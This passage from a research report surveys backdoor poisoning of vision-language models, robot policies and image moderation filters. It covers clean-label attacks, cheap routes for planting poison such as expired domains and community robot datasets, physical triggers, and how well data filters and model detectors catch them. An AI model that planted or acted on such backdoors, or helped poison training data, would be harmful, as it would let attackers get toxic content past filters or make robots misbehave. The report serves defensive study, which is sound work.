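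If a model supplies the verdicts, it could foil the attack by accident. An altered picture that also fooled Gemini would be labeled "violates" and would no longer train the filter to pass toxic content. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* reports low success rates when attacks made for one model are used on another, which suggests that this would happen rarely, at least if Gemini's encoder differs from the one the attacker targeted.

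Finally, a large platform can use more than one filter. A second model trained on different data would not contain the same backdoor, and users can report what both models miss. The second filter would offer less protection if the platform had fine-tuned both on the same poisoned pictures. Meta recommends checking both the prompts that go into a chatbot and the replies that come out, but if the same backdoored model ran both checks, the trigger might get past both.

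### When is a moderation label correct?

It is harder to check whether a photograph of a wounded soldier is "gratuitous" violence than whether a photograph shows a dog, because the answer depends on the policy and on the person applying it. Annotators for *LlavaGuard* used four levels, with "barely safe" and "moderately unsafe" in the middle. Helff and colleagues also made new examples from pictures labelled "unsafe" by changing the written policy to permit that category and switching the label to "safe". The same picture therefore appears with opposite labels, each correct under the policy that accompanies it.

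Google had the same difficulty when it tested ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench, a public collection of about 10,000 labelled images. It selected test images from the categories closest to its own policies and relabelled them under those policies. So few still counted as violent or dangerous that *ShieldGemma 2* reports mainly how well the models avoided false alarms in those two categories. Of the images acceptable under Google's violence policy, LlavaGuard flagged 87% under its own policy and 60% under Google's. Some of these flags are errors, but much of the difference between the two figures arises because the policies ban different things.

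Differences in moderation policy blur the line between clean-label and dirty-label attacks. An attacker could add a trigger to borderline pictures that were all marked "allowed". Those labels would all be correct under a lenient policy and all false under a strict one. Because the pictures contain real evidence of violence, training would tend to teach the filter to link the trigger with "allowed", even if nobody had disguised the pictures in feature space.

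Plainly false labels may be easier to hide in moderation data than in captions, because a violent picture marked "allowed" can look like one annotator's judgement. An attacker who controls the labels may therefore have little need to use a clean-label attack.

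## How would poisoned data and the trigger reach a real system?

An attacker has to poison the training data and later show the trigger to the finished model. These steps may be months apart and need different kinds of access. Robot developers share training data openly, while platforms that moderate images keep much of their data private. To deliver the trigger, a robot's attacker has to get it in front of the robot's camera, but anyone with an account can send a picture to a platform's filter.

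### Poisoned demonstrations in a shared dataset

Robot demonstrations take a long time to record, so developers pool them. *FineVLA* (2026) draws on ten open datasets with a total of 972,247 demonstrations. The smallest contributes 6,061, so someone who controlled only that dataset could poison up to 0.6% of the pool.

Many smaller collections come from individuals. LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform, lets people share recordings made in laboratories and homes. According to *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, July 2026), the LeRobot community dataset combined 481 datasets containing about 22,900 demonstrations, and nothing guaranteed that the contributors were trustworthy. Developers use community data to train base models, which other people then fine-tune. A backdoor that survived fine-tuning would reach people who had never downloaded the poisoned recordings.

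Bühler and Schutera tested how few poisoned demonstrations it takes to disable a cheap robot arm. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small, openly available VLA, on 320 recorded demonstrations of the arm picking up a blue Lego brick and placing it on a black square. They trained one model on these clean demonstrations alone, a second with one poisoned demonstration added (0.31%) and a third with three added (0.93%). The poisoned demonstrations had a trigger word in the instruction and a single fixed arm position in place of the recorded movements. This makes the attack dirty-label, because the actions no longer matched the instruction.

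Without the trigger word, all three models placed the brick correctly about half the time. With it, the unpoisoned model succeeded in 25 of 90 trials, the model with one poisoned demonstration in 6, and the model with three in none. The effect of one poisoned demonstration is fairly measured by the drop from 25 to 6, because the unfamiliar word alone lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate.

The two poisoned models also failed differently. After one poisoned demonstration, the arm still made plausible movements towards the brick but rarely finished the task. After three, it went to the attacker's fixed position and stayed there, so only the model with three had clearly learned the behaviour the attacker intended. The trigger word worked at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction, although it was always at the beginning in the training examples. The experiment covered one task,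 one model and one trigger word.

Three demonstrations may also contain more than a thousand poisoned frames. Recordings in the LeRobot community dataset average about 460 frames each, and the model would have learned from that many poisoned frames if the Lego recordings were similar in length.

Developers often process shared recordings before training, which could stop some attacks. *SmolVLA* (2025) used a VLM to rewrite the task descriptions in community datasets as short, plain sentences. That might remove an odd trigger word, but it would leave altered camera images unchanged. *VLA-Δ* (2026) uses a VLM to divide each video into stages and describe them, and people then audit a sample. A contributor to such a dataset would control the video but not the new descriptions, and clean-label attacks are designed for that situation. Converting and resizing the video might still weaken faint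 pixel changes, but neither project tested that.

### Pictures that change after publication

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that this lets an attacker replace pictures after the list is published. When an internet domain expires because its owner stopped paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

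Researchers calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. On the day another collection, COYO-700M, was released, domains costing less than $1,000 in total hosted 0.1% of its images. To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images.

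Someone who buys a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, so a method like CBV suits this route. However, CBV's poisoning rate of 5% is 500 times the share that $60 would have bought.

Carlini and colleagues also tested how replacing a few pictures could affect an image filter. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures that the dataset had marked as unsafe, or 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions unchanged. They then trained a CLIP model on the result. In more than 90% of cases, the attack made the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag a picture they had chosen in advance.

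This is the best evidence that someone without access to a platform could influence a filter through public data. But the attack works on one chosen picture and has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. It is also not a clean-label attack, because the replacement pictures did not have to match their captions. A published fingerprint for each image file would reveal the replacement if users checked it.

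### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

$60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is about 40,000 images. That may be far too few if an attack depends on the share of data that is poisoned, but plenty if it depends on the number of poisoned images.

The best evidence comes from text models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the attack.

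*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model that uses software tools. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and no backdoor worked with fewer than 750. That is three times the figure for gibberish, so the number needed evidently varies with the task.

The number of training examples an attack needs also varies with the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of up to ten phrases, all of which had to be present. With ten phrases, most training runs failed to learn the rule to the required accuracy, even from 10,000 examples.

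*Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports a case where the poisoned share of the training data did matter. Doubling the clean data neutralised the attack when every model update used the entire training set, but part of the backdoor survived when each update used a small random batch, as is usual for large models. A likely reason is that extra clean data dilutes the poison in every full-set update, while some small batches still contain several poisoned examples by chance.

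All this evidence comes from text, and the attackers could write the response they wanted into the training data. The clean-label experiments on VLMs don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned pictures matters more. CBV worked better at higher poisoning rates, but in a dataset of fixed size the number and the share rise together. The toy model of the dog classifier suggests that the number matters more, because ordinary photographs leave the trigger's weight unchanged however many there are. To test this, researchers would need to hold the number of poisoned pictures constant and add clean ones.

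An attacker could need far more poisoned demonstrations in shared robot data if success depends on the poisoning rate rather than the number of poisoned demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera estimate that a 1% rate would take about 230 poisoned demonstrations in the LeRobot community dataset and about 9,700 in the *FineVLA* pool. If only the number matters, a handful might be enough in either, although the greater variety of tasks could raise that number. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the rate or the number matters.

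### A pattern in a file or an object in a room

Someone uploading a picture controls every pixel of the file, so they can add a faint digital trigger like CBV's exactly as it appeared in training, without worrying about lighting or camera angle. The platform may resize or compress the picture, which could weaken the trigger, but the attacker can see whether the picture gets through and try another version if it doesn't.

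An attacker can rarely edit a robot's camera feed, and one who can has already broken into the system. The trigger can instead be a word in the instruction or an object in the scene. A trigger word like the one in the Lego experiment is useful mainly to someone who can insert text into another person's instruction, because anyone who controls the whole instruction can usually ask the robot for something else.

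A trigger object is easier to place in some settings than in others. An attacker could send a parcel with a particular sticker on it to a warehouse, but would need a way to get the object into a private kitchen. The robot must then recognise the object at different distances and angles and in different light. In *Robot Collapse*, steep camera angles were enough to stop the trigger from working.

Clean-label attacks can use physical triggers too. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Narcissus* that their optimised trigger worked when placed in the physical world. But the trigger was a printed-looking pattern, which people would be more likely to notice than an everyday object.

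Dao, Doan and Wong used ordinary objects as triggers in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (AAAI 2026). In one task, the model had to recognise 100 people, and the triggers were accessories such as sunglasses and a fake beard. In the other, it had to recognise 46 kinds of animal, and the trigger was a tennis ball or a phone placed beside a cat. For example, the attacker wanted the model to classify a cat beside a tennis ball as a koala.

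The poisoned pictures are correctly labelled pictures of koalas with small pixel changes, and none contains the trigger object, a tennis ball. The changes make these pictures affect training much as photographs of cats with real tennis balls would if they were falsely labelled as koalas. Dao and colleagues tried three ways to calculate the changes, and an improved form of the gradient matching in *Sleeper Agent* worked best overall.

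The clean-label attack was compared with two dirty-label attacks. One pasted a digital image of the trigger object into the training photographs, and the other used photographs of the real object. All the tests used photographs of the real object. Each attack poisoned 26 to 30 pictures, less than 0.3% of the data, and the victim then fine-tuned the whole network.

| Trigger | Pasted object, false labels | Real object, false labels | Gradient matching, correct labels |
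|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 17% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Fake beard | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| Phone | 1% | 56% | 62% |

The pasted image did much worse than the real object in every test. Dao and colleagues suggest that the model memorises the pasted pattern and fails to recognise the real object when its size, position or lighting changes. A high success rate with a digital trigger is therefore poor evidence that a printed or physical version would work in front of a robot.

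Accessories on a face were easier triggers than objects beside an animal, probably because accessories stay in roughly the same place and cover features the model needs. Robot manipulation is more like the animal task, since an object can be anywhere on the table and take up little of the picture.

Correct labels did not weaken the attack, but the comparison favours the clean-label version. It used half of the photographs of the object to compute the poison, while the dirty-label attack added only about 30 of them to the training data. The success rates also cover every photograph of the object, including those used to compute the poison, so the attack might do worse on new photographs. For the tennis ball, the difference between 75% and 73% is smaller than the variation between training runs.

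### How much the attacker has to know

The physical attack depended heavily on knowing the victim's network design. When Dao and colleagues computed the poison on one design and attacked another, the success rate never exceeded 2.4%. When they computed it on four designs together, the success rate was 87% to 94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth, a small transformer. But those four included every design they attacked, so the test doesn't show how well the attack works when the attacker has no idea which design the victim will use.

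The attack also succeeded more often when more pictures were poisoned. In separate tests with the tennis ball, the success rate was 16.5% when 2.5% of the koala pictures were poisoned, 65% at 10%, and 93% at 30%. Koalas are only one category, so even 30% of their pictures is a small part of the whole dataset.

It is hard to predict which object will work as a trigger. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tested seven accessories on two pairs of people in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, an earlier version of the work. A sticker on the face never worked for one pair but worked 65% of the time for the other. A face mask worked 94% and 59% of the time for the two pairs.

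Objects that resemble the trigger can also activate the backdoor. In the 2024 tests, look-alikes of the fake beard activated it 51% of the time, and look-alikes of the sunglasses less than 1% of the time. The model also misidentified 12% to 14% of photographs in which other people wore the real accessory. An extra term in the attack's objective reduced this to 2% to 4%, but barely changed the rates for look-alikes. If half the cups in a kitchen activated a robot's backdoor, the robot would soon appear faulty, and someone might investigate.

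All of these experiments used classifiers and still photographs. None involved a VLM, a moderation model or a moving robot. They show that correctly labelled data can plant a backdoor that a real object triggers, but not that a robot would act on that trigger.

### Easier ways to do the same damage

A clean-label attacker has to guess which dataset the victim will use, learn something about the victim's model, prepare the pictures and then wait for the victim to train on them. Other attacks are often easier. Someone who can put an object in front of a robot can also put a printed instruction there, or move the object the robot is meant to pick up. Someone working remotely can publish a tampered model instead of tampered data. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that anyone can upload a fine-tuned model to a public repository, and that people often choose models by their benchmark scores.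 The publisher controls all the training and can test the backdoor before releasing the model.

For an attacker who can contribute only recordings, the choice of attack depends on whether anyone will replay them. If nobody will, the attacker can use false demonstrations like those in the Lego experiment, which are simpler to make than carefully altered images. Keeping the labels correct is worth the extra work when the victim trains its own model and checks the data first.

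Poisoning a moderation model is rarely worthwhile just to get one harmful picture past it. Filters such as Llama Guard 4 already miss many violations, and an attacker with a copy of a filter can look for adversarial changes that fool it. A backdoor makes more sense against a private filter, because adversarial pictures made for one model rarely fooled another in tests by Shi and colleagues. One trigger could also work on many pictures, and the attacker could share it. But the attacker would still need to get poisoned data into the platform's training set, and couldn't check whether the backdoor worked until the new filter was running.

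There is little evidence of real attacks. *!Imperio, smolVLA* mentions that malicious text spread across the internet reportedly undermined the safeguards of Grok, a chatbot, but its source is a social-media post. The case also did not involve altered pictures or a robot. The robot and moderation attacks described so far were all experiments by researchers.

Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for real poisoning by checking for domains that had new owners and now served different pictures. In the smaller dataset, they found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains with changed pictures and found nothing malicious. Their data came from 2021 and 2022, so the search can't rule out later attacks. It might also have missed an attacker who changed the pictures only slightly, as a clean-label attacker would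 try to do.

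## Why does inspecting the training data miss it?

Carlini and colleagues searched for poisoning by checking which web domains had changed hands. Most people who download a dataset would instead check the examples, either by looking at a sample or by running software that compares each picture with its label, its caption or other pictures. Clean-label attacks use correct labels to pass the simplest of these checks. In tests published in 2026, some of the more elaborate filters found nearly all of the clean-label poison in a dataset and others found none.

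### Looking at a sample

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 5% of a dataset of 100,000 captioned pictures, and a reviewer looks at 500 pictures chosen at random. About 25 of them will be poisoned. The chance that the reviewer finds at least one is

$$1-(1-rp)^n$$

where $r$ is the poisoning rate, $n$ is the number of pictures reviewed and $p$ is the probability of recognising a poisoned picture on sight. With obvious label errors, such as a caption about dogs under a photograph of people, $p$ might be 0.9. With a clean-label picture it might be 0.01.

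| Poisoning rate | Chance of finding one, $p=0.01$ | Chance of finding one, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 36% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the dataset contains 100 poisoned pictures, and most samples of 500 include none of them. Looking at more pictures solves this for label errors, since about 3,300 would give a 95% chance of finding one. It helps much less with clean-label poison, because a reviewer with $p=0.01$ who looked at all 100,000 pictures would still have a 37% chance of finding nothing.

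The recognition rate of 0.01 is only an assumption. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, *Meta-Sift*, in which 48 professional annotators inspected pictures from 16 attacks. They missed over 86% of the poisoned pictures that had altered content and unchanged labels, so they recognized at most 14%, compared with the assumed 1%. At 5% poisoning, a reviewer with a 14% recognition rate would flag at least one poisoned picture in 97% of samples.

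But Han and colleagues describe the annotators' performance as close to chance, which suggests that they flagged clean pictures about as often as poisoned ones. A reviewer who flags 14% of everything would flag three or four poisoned pictures in the sample of 500, along with about 66 clean ones, and couldn't tell them apart.

### How well hidden are CBV's pictures?

Guo and colleagues describe the pictures poisoned by CBV, the attack that redraws part of each photograph with an image generator, as "nearly indistinguishable from clean ones". In an appendix, they also call the changes imperceptible to human observers, but their measurements don't support this stronger claim. The structural similarity score (SSIM) compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. CBV's pictures score 0.71 against their originals, or 0.55 without the mask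 that confines the redrawing to the main object.

The object itself probably changed more than the 0.71 score reflects, because the pixels outside the mask are copied from the original. If the mask covered half the picture and the other half scored 1, the redrawn half would have to score about 0.43.

Guo and colleagues say that they aim for pictures that look natural rather than close to the original, and that they report SSIM only for reference. This aim is sensible, because someone inspecting a downloaded dataset usually has no originals to compare. But their only evidence that the pictures look natural is the examples in the paper. They did not ask anyone to pick out poisoned pictures, and they did not run any filter on the training data. The defences they tested all work on the trained model or its inputs.

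They also claim that the changes to CBV's pictures are much harder to see than those of any earlier method. Their evidence is side-by-side examples in which the older methods leave visible speckle, but they give no similarity scores for those methods. The settings may have made the speckle worse, because the older methods ran with a "perturbation rate" of 0.1. If that means a tenth of the brightness range, it allows changes of about 25 levels out of 255, while Han and colleagues describe 8 and 16 as the common limits.

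Comparing the training images with their originals would expose CBV wherever the originals are public. The captioning experiments used altered pictures from MSCOCO, a public collection, so anyone with a trusted copy could find every changed file automatically. If an attacker published new photographs instead, there would be no public originals to compare them with. The generator may still leave statistical traces in the redrawn area that software for detecting generated images could find, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

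### Checking labels and captions

A label-consistency check compares each label with a second opinion from another person or a model. It suits dirty-label attacks, where the second opinion will usually differ from the label. A person's second opinion on a clean-label picture will agree with the label. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) accept in *HalluProbe*, a later paper on detecting backdoored VLMs, that cleaning methods based on wrong or unusual labels work less well against clean-label poison.

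A model's prediction might differ from the label even when a person would agree with the label. In a feature collision, the altered picture of a dog has features close to those of a picture of a person with the trigger, so a model with a similar encoder might label it "person". That mismatch is a sign of the attack, but the usual response is to ask a human to check the label. The human sees a dog, confirms the label and puts the poisoned picture back in the dataset. A reviewer who knew about clean-label attacks would instead investigate why the model made such an odd mistake.

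Image-text similarity filters automate the comparison for captions. A model such as CLIP turns the picture $x$ and the caption $c$ into vectors, and the filter removes pairs whose vectors point in different directions:

$$\text{similarity}(x,c)=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\psi(c)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\psi(c)\|}$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder and $\psi$ is the text encoder. Dirty-label captions should score badly. Shadowcast's captions are rewritten to stress what the picture shows, so they might score well with an encoder that Shadowcast's pixel changes don't fool.

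CBV could be vulnerable to this filter. It steers each redrawn picture towards a person in CLIP's feature space while the caption still describes a dog, so the similarity between picture and caption should drop. The drop may be small, though, because the redrawn picture still looks like a dog to a human and probably, to some extent, to CLIP. Ordinary captions vary widely in how fully they describe a picture, so a threshold low enough to keep the vague ones might keep the poisoned pairs too. Guo and colleagues did not publish the scores of their clean and poisoned pairs, which could have settled the question.

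### Searching for outliers

Other filters search for pictures that a model processes differently from the rest of their category, whether or not the labels are right. The owner trains a model on the suspect data, then uses the model's features to examine the same data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends this kind of check for clean-label attacks, but warns that feature-collision poison can lie so close to legitimate data that plain spectral filters miss it.

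Activation clustering takes the numbers in the model's final layer for every picture labelled "dog", splits the pictures into two groups and flags the smaller one. After a dirty-label attack, one group should contain real dogs and the other should contain pictures of people with the trigger added. After a clean-label attack, all the pictures show dogs, so the groups may reflect breed or background instead. The method also produces a smaller group when no pictures are poisoned. *GradSentry* (2026), which tested filters for language-model training data, found signs that clustering methods flag groups even in clean data.

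Spectral signatures, another standard filter, finds the direction $v$ in which the features of a category vary most, and scores each picture by its distance from the average along that direction:

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the picture's feature vector and $\bar h$ is the category's average. The highest scores mark the suspects. If the trigger changes the features more than differences between dogs do, the poisoned pictures stand out. If not, $v$ picks up some ordinary difference, and the filter throws away unusual dogs. A refinement called SPECTRE rescales the features so that ordinary variation counts for less.

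Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested eight existing detectors and their own against four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks were the label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues; SIG, which adds a wave pattern; BAAT, which changes an attribute of the picture's content; and COMBAT, which trains a network to produce the trigger. COMBAT poisoned 5% of the training set, and the others poisoned 1% each.

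| Detector | Label-consistent | SIG | BAAT | COMBAT | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 100% | 99.8% | 97% | 38% | 0–33% |
| FLARE | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0.2% | 0–21% |
| AGPD | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3–18% |
| PSBD | 96% | 3% | 0.2% | 14% | 19–26% |
| SCAn | wrong category | wrong category | wrong category | 98% | 0% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 75% | 100% | 91% | 96% | 5% |
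| Beatrix | 100% | 99% | 90% | 95% | 3–5% |
| Confusion Training | 100% | 99% | 100% | 91% | 1–5% |
| SCR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.96% | 1–2% |

These results show that filters can find clean-label poison. Beatrix and Confusion Training caught about 90% or more of it in every attack. Confusion Training did worse on some dirty-label attacks and missed two of them completely. But an owner can't easily predict how well a filter will work. Confusion Training found all of the BAAT poison in CIFAR-10 and none of it in Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 categories. SPECTRE's figures are too favourable, because the researchers gave it the targeted category and the number of poisoned pictures.

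SCR, the new method, uses 30 trusted pictures from each category. For every suspect picture it finds the mixture of trusted pictures that best reproduces its features, then subtracts that mixture:

$$r_i=h_i-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,h^{\text{trusted}}_j$$

The remainder $r_i$ is whatever the trusted dogs can't account for. An unusual dog can also leave a large remainder, so SCR searches each category for a direction that many remainders share, as they would if the pictures contained the same trigger. When Yang and colleagues instead ranked pictures by remainder size alone, average detection across all twelve clean-label and dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 70%.

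In the BAAT test, SCR flagged about 1,200 clean pictures along with the 500 poisoned ones. After removal and retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1%. Losing the clean pictures did little harm to overall accuracy, which stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a model trained on clean data.

The trusted pictures must come from a source free of poisoned ones. Han and colleagues report that *Meta-Sift* found five defences of this general kind failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. In three of the four clean-label tests, the attacker had poisoned a tenth of the target category, so 30 pictures drawn from the suspect dataset would have included about three poisoned ones.

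All four attacks also leave their trigger in the training pictures, so the poisoned pictures have something in common. The poisoned pictures from feature collision, gradient matching and CBV do not contain the trigger. They may still share a direction in feature space, but the tests of SCR do not show whether it is strong enough to detect.

An attacker can also make a visible trigger harder to filter by choosing which pictures to poison. Han and colleagues tested three backdoors made this way, called Wicked Oddities, along with *Narcissus*, each at a 1% poisoning rate, and measured how often each attack still worked after filtering and retraining. Activation clustering cut the success rate of *Narcissus* from 91% to 4%, but the other three still worked 89% to 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as before. After SPECTRE filtering, the version that uses the SIG pattern still worked 76%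 of the time, although SPECTRE had found 99.8% of ordinary SIG poison in the other study. The difference may be due to the choice of pictures or to the extra information SPECTRE received in that study. FLARE reduced the success rates of the three Wicked Oddities attacks to 10% or less, but it did so by discarding so much data that the model's accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

A test can also overstate how well a filter works if it uses a higher share of poisoned examples than the attack did, because filters usually find a large group more easily than a small one. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) applied activation clustering and spectral signatures to clean-label poison in data from event-based sensors. In one test, the filter received 592 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 16.5%, while the attack had used a rate of 10%.

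### Comparing each picture with its neighbours

A nearest-neighbour check compares a picture's label with the labels of the pictures closest to it in feature space. It should be good at detecting feature collision, which moves a correctly labelled picture of a dog in among pictures of people, so that the dog picture's label differs from its neighbours' labels.

Han and colleagues tested a version called Deep k-NN on three clean-label attacks, including feature collision and gradient matching. These attacks aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen picture without a trigger, so they were not backdoors, but they disguise training pictures in similar ways. Deep k-NN found between 19 and 219 of 500 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, with more found when the attacker made larger pixel changes. Gradient matching was the hardest to detect, with 19 to 56 found, probably because it doesn't need to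 move a picture close to another category.

Another filter, EPIC, removes pictures whose gradients are isolated from the rest. In one gradient-matching test, it discarded about 20,200 of the 50,000 training pictures but only 60 of the 500 poisoned ones. Discarding the same number at random would have removed about 200 poisoned pictures.

Even so, the attacks rarely worked after filtering. In that test, the success rate fell from 95% to 5% with EPIC and to 10% with Deep k-NN, which had found just 39 of the poisoned pictures. But the model's accuracy also fell by about five percentage points after Deep k-NN had removed only 225 pictures, or 0.45% of the data. Removing so little data shouldn't lower accuracy that much. Something else about the training may have differed and contributed to the drop in attack success, so these results don't show that a weak filter is enough.

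Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts from a few pictures that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned, then flags others that resemble the poisoned ones. With 20 clean pictures and 2 poisoned ones, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures in every CIFAR-10 test of these attacks, and discarded less than 2% of the data. It did less well on the four backdoors, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time. One or two confirmed examples can lead to hundreds more, but someone has to find the first ones, and the annotators in *Meta-Sift* mostly could not.

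### Data without categories

Most of these filters compare a picture with others in its category, but captioned photographs and robot demonstrations have no fixed categories. An owner could group captions by the objects they mention, but a photograph of a dog on a sofa would belong to two groups. Parsons and Li identify a similar problem in driving data, where a scene contains many objects and a detector returns a varying number of boxes, so it is unclear what single set of features a filter should compare. The trigger also occupies a small part of the scene, so a summary of the whole scene dilutes it. Parsons and Li argue this from the design of the filters and did not run them.

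Two filters made for VLMs don't rely on categories. They examine attention, which is how much weight the model gives to each part of its input. According to *HalluProbe*, BYE searches for training examples in which attention concentrates abnormally on one region, as it might on a trigger. TCAP examines how attention divides between the system's instructions, the image and the user's question. When BYE was adapted to judge whole models and tested only on dirty-label attacks, it recognised 22 or 23 of every 24 models with a patch backdoor, but only 5 to 10 when the trigger was a colour change. CBV's training pictures don't contain the trigger, so there may be no suspicious region for BYE to find.

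### Reviewing robot demonstrations

A reviewer of robot data has to watch whole recordings. The LeRobot community dataset has more than 10 million frames, and replaying 500 demonstrations would cover about 2% of it. It is unproven that three false demonstrations could plant a backdoor in a dataset of that size, but if they could, a reviewer who replayed 500 demonstrations at random would have only a 6% chance of seeing one of the three.

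Replaying a demonstration is also a poor test for a clean-label attack, because the reviewer checks whether the arm did what the instruction asked, and it did. The alteration is in the camera frames. In the driving experiment by Kalra and colleagues, about 2.3% of frames contained the patch, which would be 11 frames in a recording of average length. A reviewer might notice a bright patch that flashed on and off, but would probably miss a faint one. Looking at a few still frames from each recording would often miss both. Software could compare neighbouring frames and flag anything that appears for an instant, which isn't possible with separate photographs.

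That check would not flag a real object on the table. If a sticker is in view whenever the gripper closes, each recording looks normal on its own. The pattern shows up only across recordings, and finding it would mean listing the objects in every frame and counting how often each appears with each movement. With hundreds of objects and many kinds of movement, some would coincide by chance, as the background colour and the book-pulling motion did in the experiment by Agia and colleagues.

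### Reviewing toxic images

Some moderation datasets, such as LlavaGuard's, are small enough to check completely. But if an attacker had poisoned 1% of LlavaGuard's roughly 4,600 training examples, a reviewer with a 1% chance of recognizing each poisoned example would have a 5% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 500, and a 37% chance after checking all 4,600.

Larger datasets get less human attention. A model labeled ShieldGemma 2's training pictures, and platforms have good reason to limit their staff's exposure to violence and abuse. Reviewers are likely to spend their time on borderline cases and pictures marked as violations, so the least scrutiny goes to the harmless pictures marked "allowed", which an attacker would poison to get toxic content through.

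An owner could run an existing moderation model over the "allowed" pictures and examine any it flags. If the attacker had given a garden photograph the features of a violent one, the model might classify it as violent. In tests by Shi and colleagues, altered pictures that fooled one moderation model rarely fooled another. The most useful checker is therefore probably the base model that the owner plans to fine-tune, because the poison has to work on that model's encoder. But moderation models also flag many harmless pictures, so the owner could easily dismiss a few poisoned garden photographs as false alarms.

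## Which defences help once inspection has failed?

A poisoned dataset that passes inspection does no harm until someone trains a model on it and an attacker shows that model the trigger. An owner can still control where training data comes from, test or repair the trained model, check its inputs while it runs, or limit what its outputs can do. Researchers tested most of these defences on attacks with false labels or tampered training, so the results may not hold for clean-label poison. This matters less for defences outside the model, such as a limit on how hard a robot arm can push, which works the same way however the backdoor got there.

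### Before and during training

A provenance record lists where each training example came from and which models trained on it. An owner who later finds a backdoor can use the record to remove one contributor's data and retrain, although it can't show that a picture is poisoned. File fingerprints can reveal replaced pictures, but they don't help if the publisher poisoned the dataset from the start, as Guo and colleagues assume for CBV.

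Trusted examples are probably the most useful thing to collect at this stage, because several later defences compare a suspect model's behaviour with known clean behaviour. A few dozen may be enough, but they have to come from outside the suspect dataset, as with data filters. A robot laboratory can record its own demonstrations, and a platform can commission photographs.

Image augmentation randomly changes training pictures, for example by cropping or blurring them, so that the model relies less on fine detail. It takes little compute and should weaken poison that depends on exact pixel values, as strong blurring did with the original Checkerboard pattern. CBV redraws whole objects, so a light blur probably wouldn't remove its changes.

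Replacing downloaded photographs with computer-generated ones is not a safe defence either, because CBV shows that generated pictures can carry a backdoor. Owners who generate the pictures themselves keep CBV's attacker out of the process but still have to trust the generator.

### Testing the trained model

Some defences look for signs of a backdoor in the trained model. Neural Cleanse, designed for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign any picture to a given category. If one category needs an unusually small change, the method has probably found a trigger. A vision-language model has no fixed list of categories to search, so the method is hard to transfer.

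In *HalluProbe*, Guo and colleagues, the group behind CBV, use a side effect of poisoning instead. A model trained on many false captions about dogs becomes slightly too ready to write "dog", even without the trigger. Normally the picture overrides this tendency. HalluProbe brings it out by adding heavy noise to an ordinary photograph and scoring each possible next word $y$ as

$$\ell(y)=(1+\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{noisy}}(y)-\lambda\,\ell_{\text{clear}}(y)$$

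Here $\ell_{\text{noisy}}$ and $\ell_{\text{clear}}$ are the model's scores for the word given the noisy and the clear picture, and $\lambda$ is set to 1. The subtraction penalises words that the clear picture supports, which leaves the words the model tends to write regardless of the picture. One backdoored model described a skier in mid-air as a dog skiing in a blue jacket.

HalluProbe then produces a second description using a method that suppresses such errors, and keeps only the words from the first description that are missing from the second. It repeats this for 100 photographs and pools the words. In a clean model the errors vary from picture to picture, but in a backdoored model one word dominates. HalluProbe flags a model if the gap between the shares of the two most common words exceeds 0.023. For example, if "dog" made up 60 of 1,000 pooled words and the next most common word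 made up 30, the gap would be 0.03 and the model would be flagged.

Guo and colleagues tested HalluProbe, a backdoor detector, on three VLMs and six attacks, with 24 backdoored and 24 clean models for each combination. It classified between 87.5% and 97.9% of the models correctly, depending on the combination. Neural Cleanse found at least 22 of every 24 backdoored models when the trigger was a patch, but only 5 to 8 when it was a colour change. HalluProbe found 19 to 21 of every 24 models with a colour-change trigger.

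The results are less reassuring for someone screening downloaded models, because most of those are presumably clean. Across all the tests, HalluProbe found 94% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7% of the clean ones. If ten of 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, HalluProbe would flag about nine of them at those rates, along with about 69 clean models. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate or repair a model, but it doesn't prove an attack.

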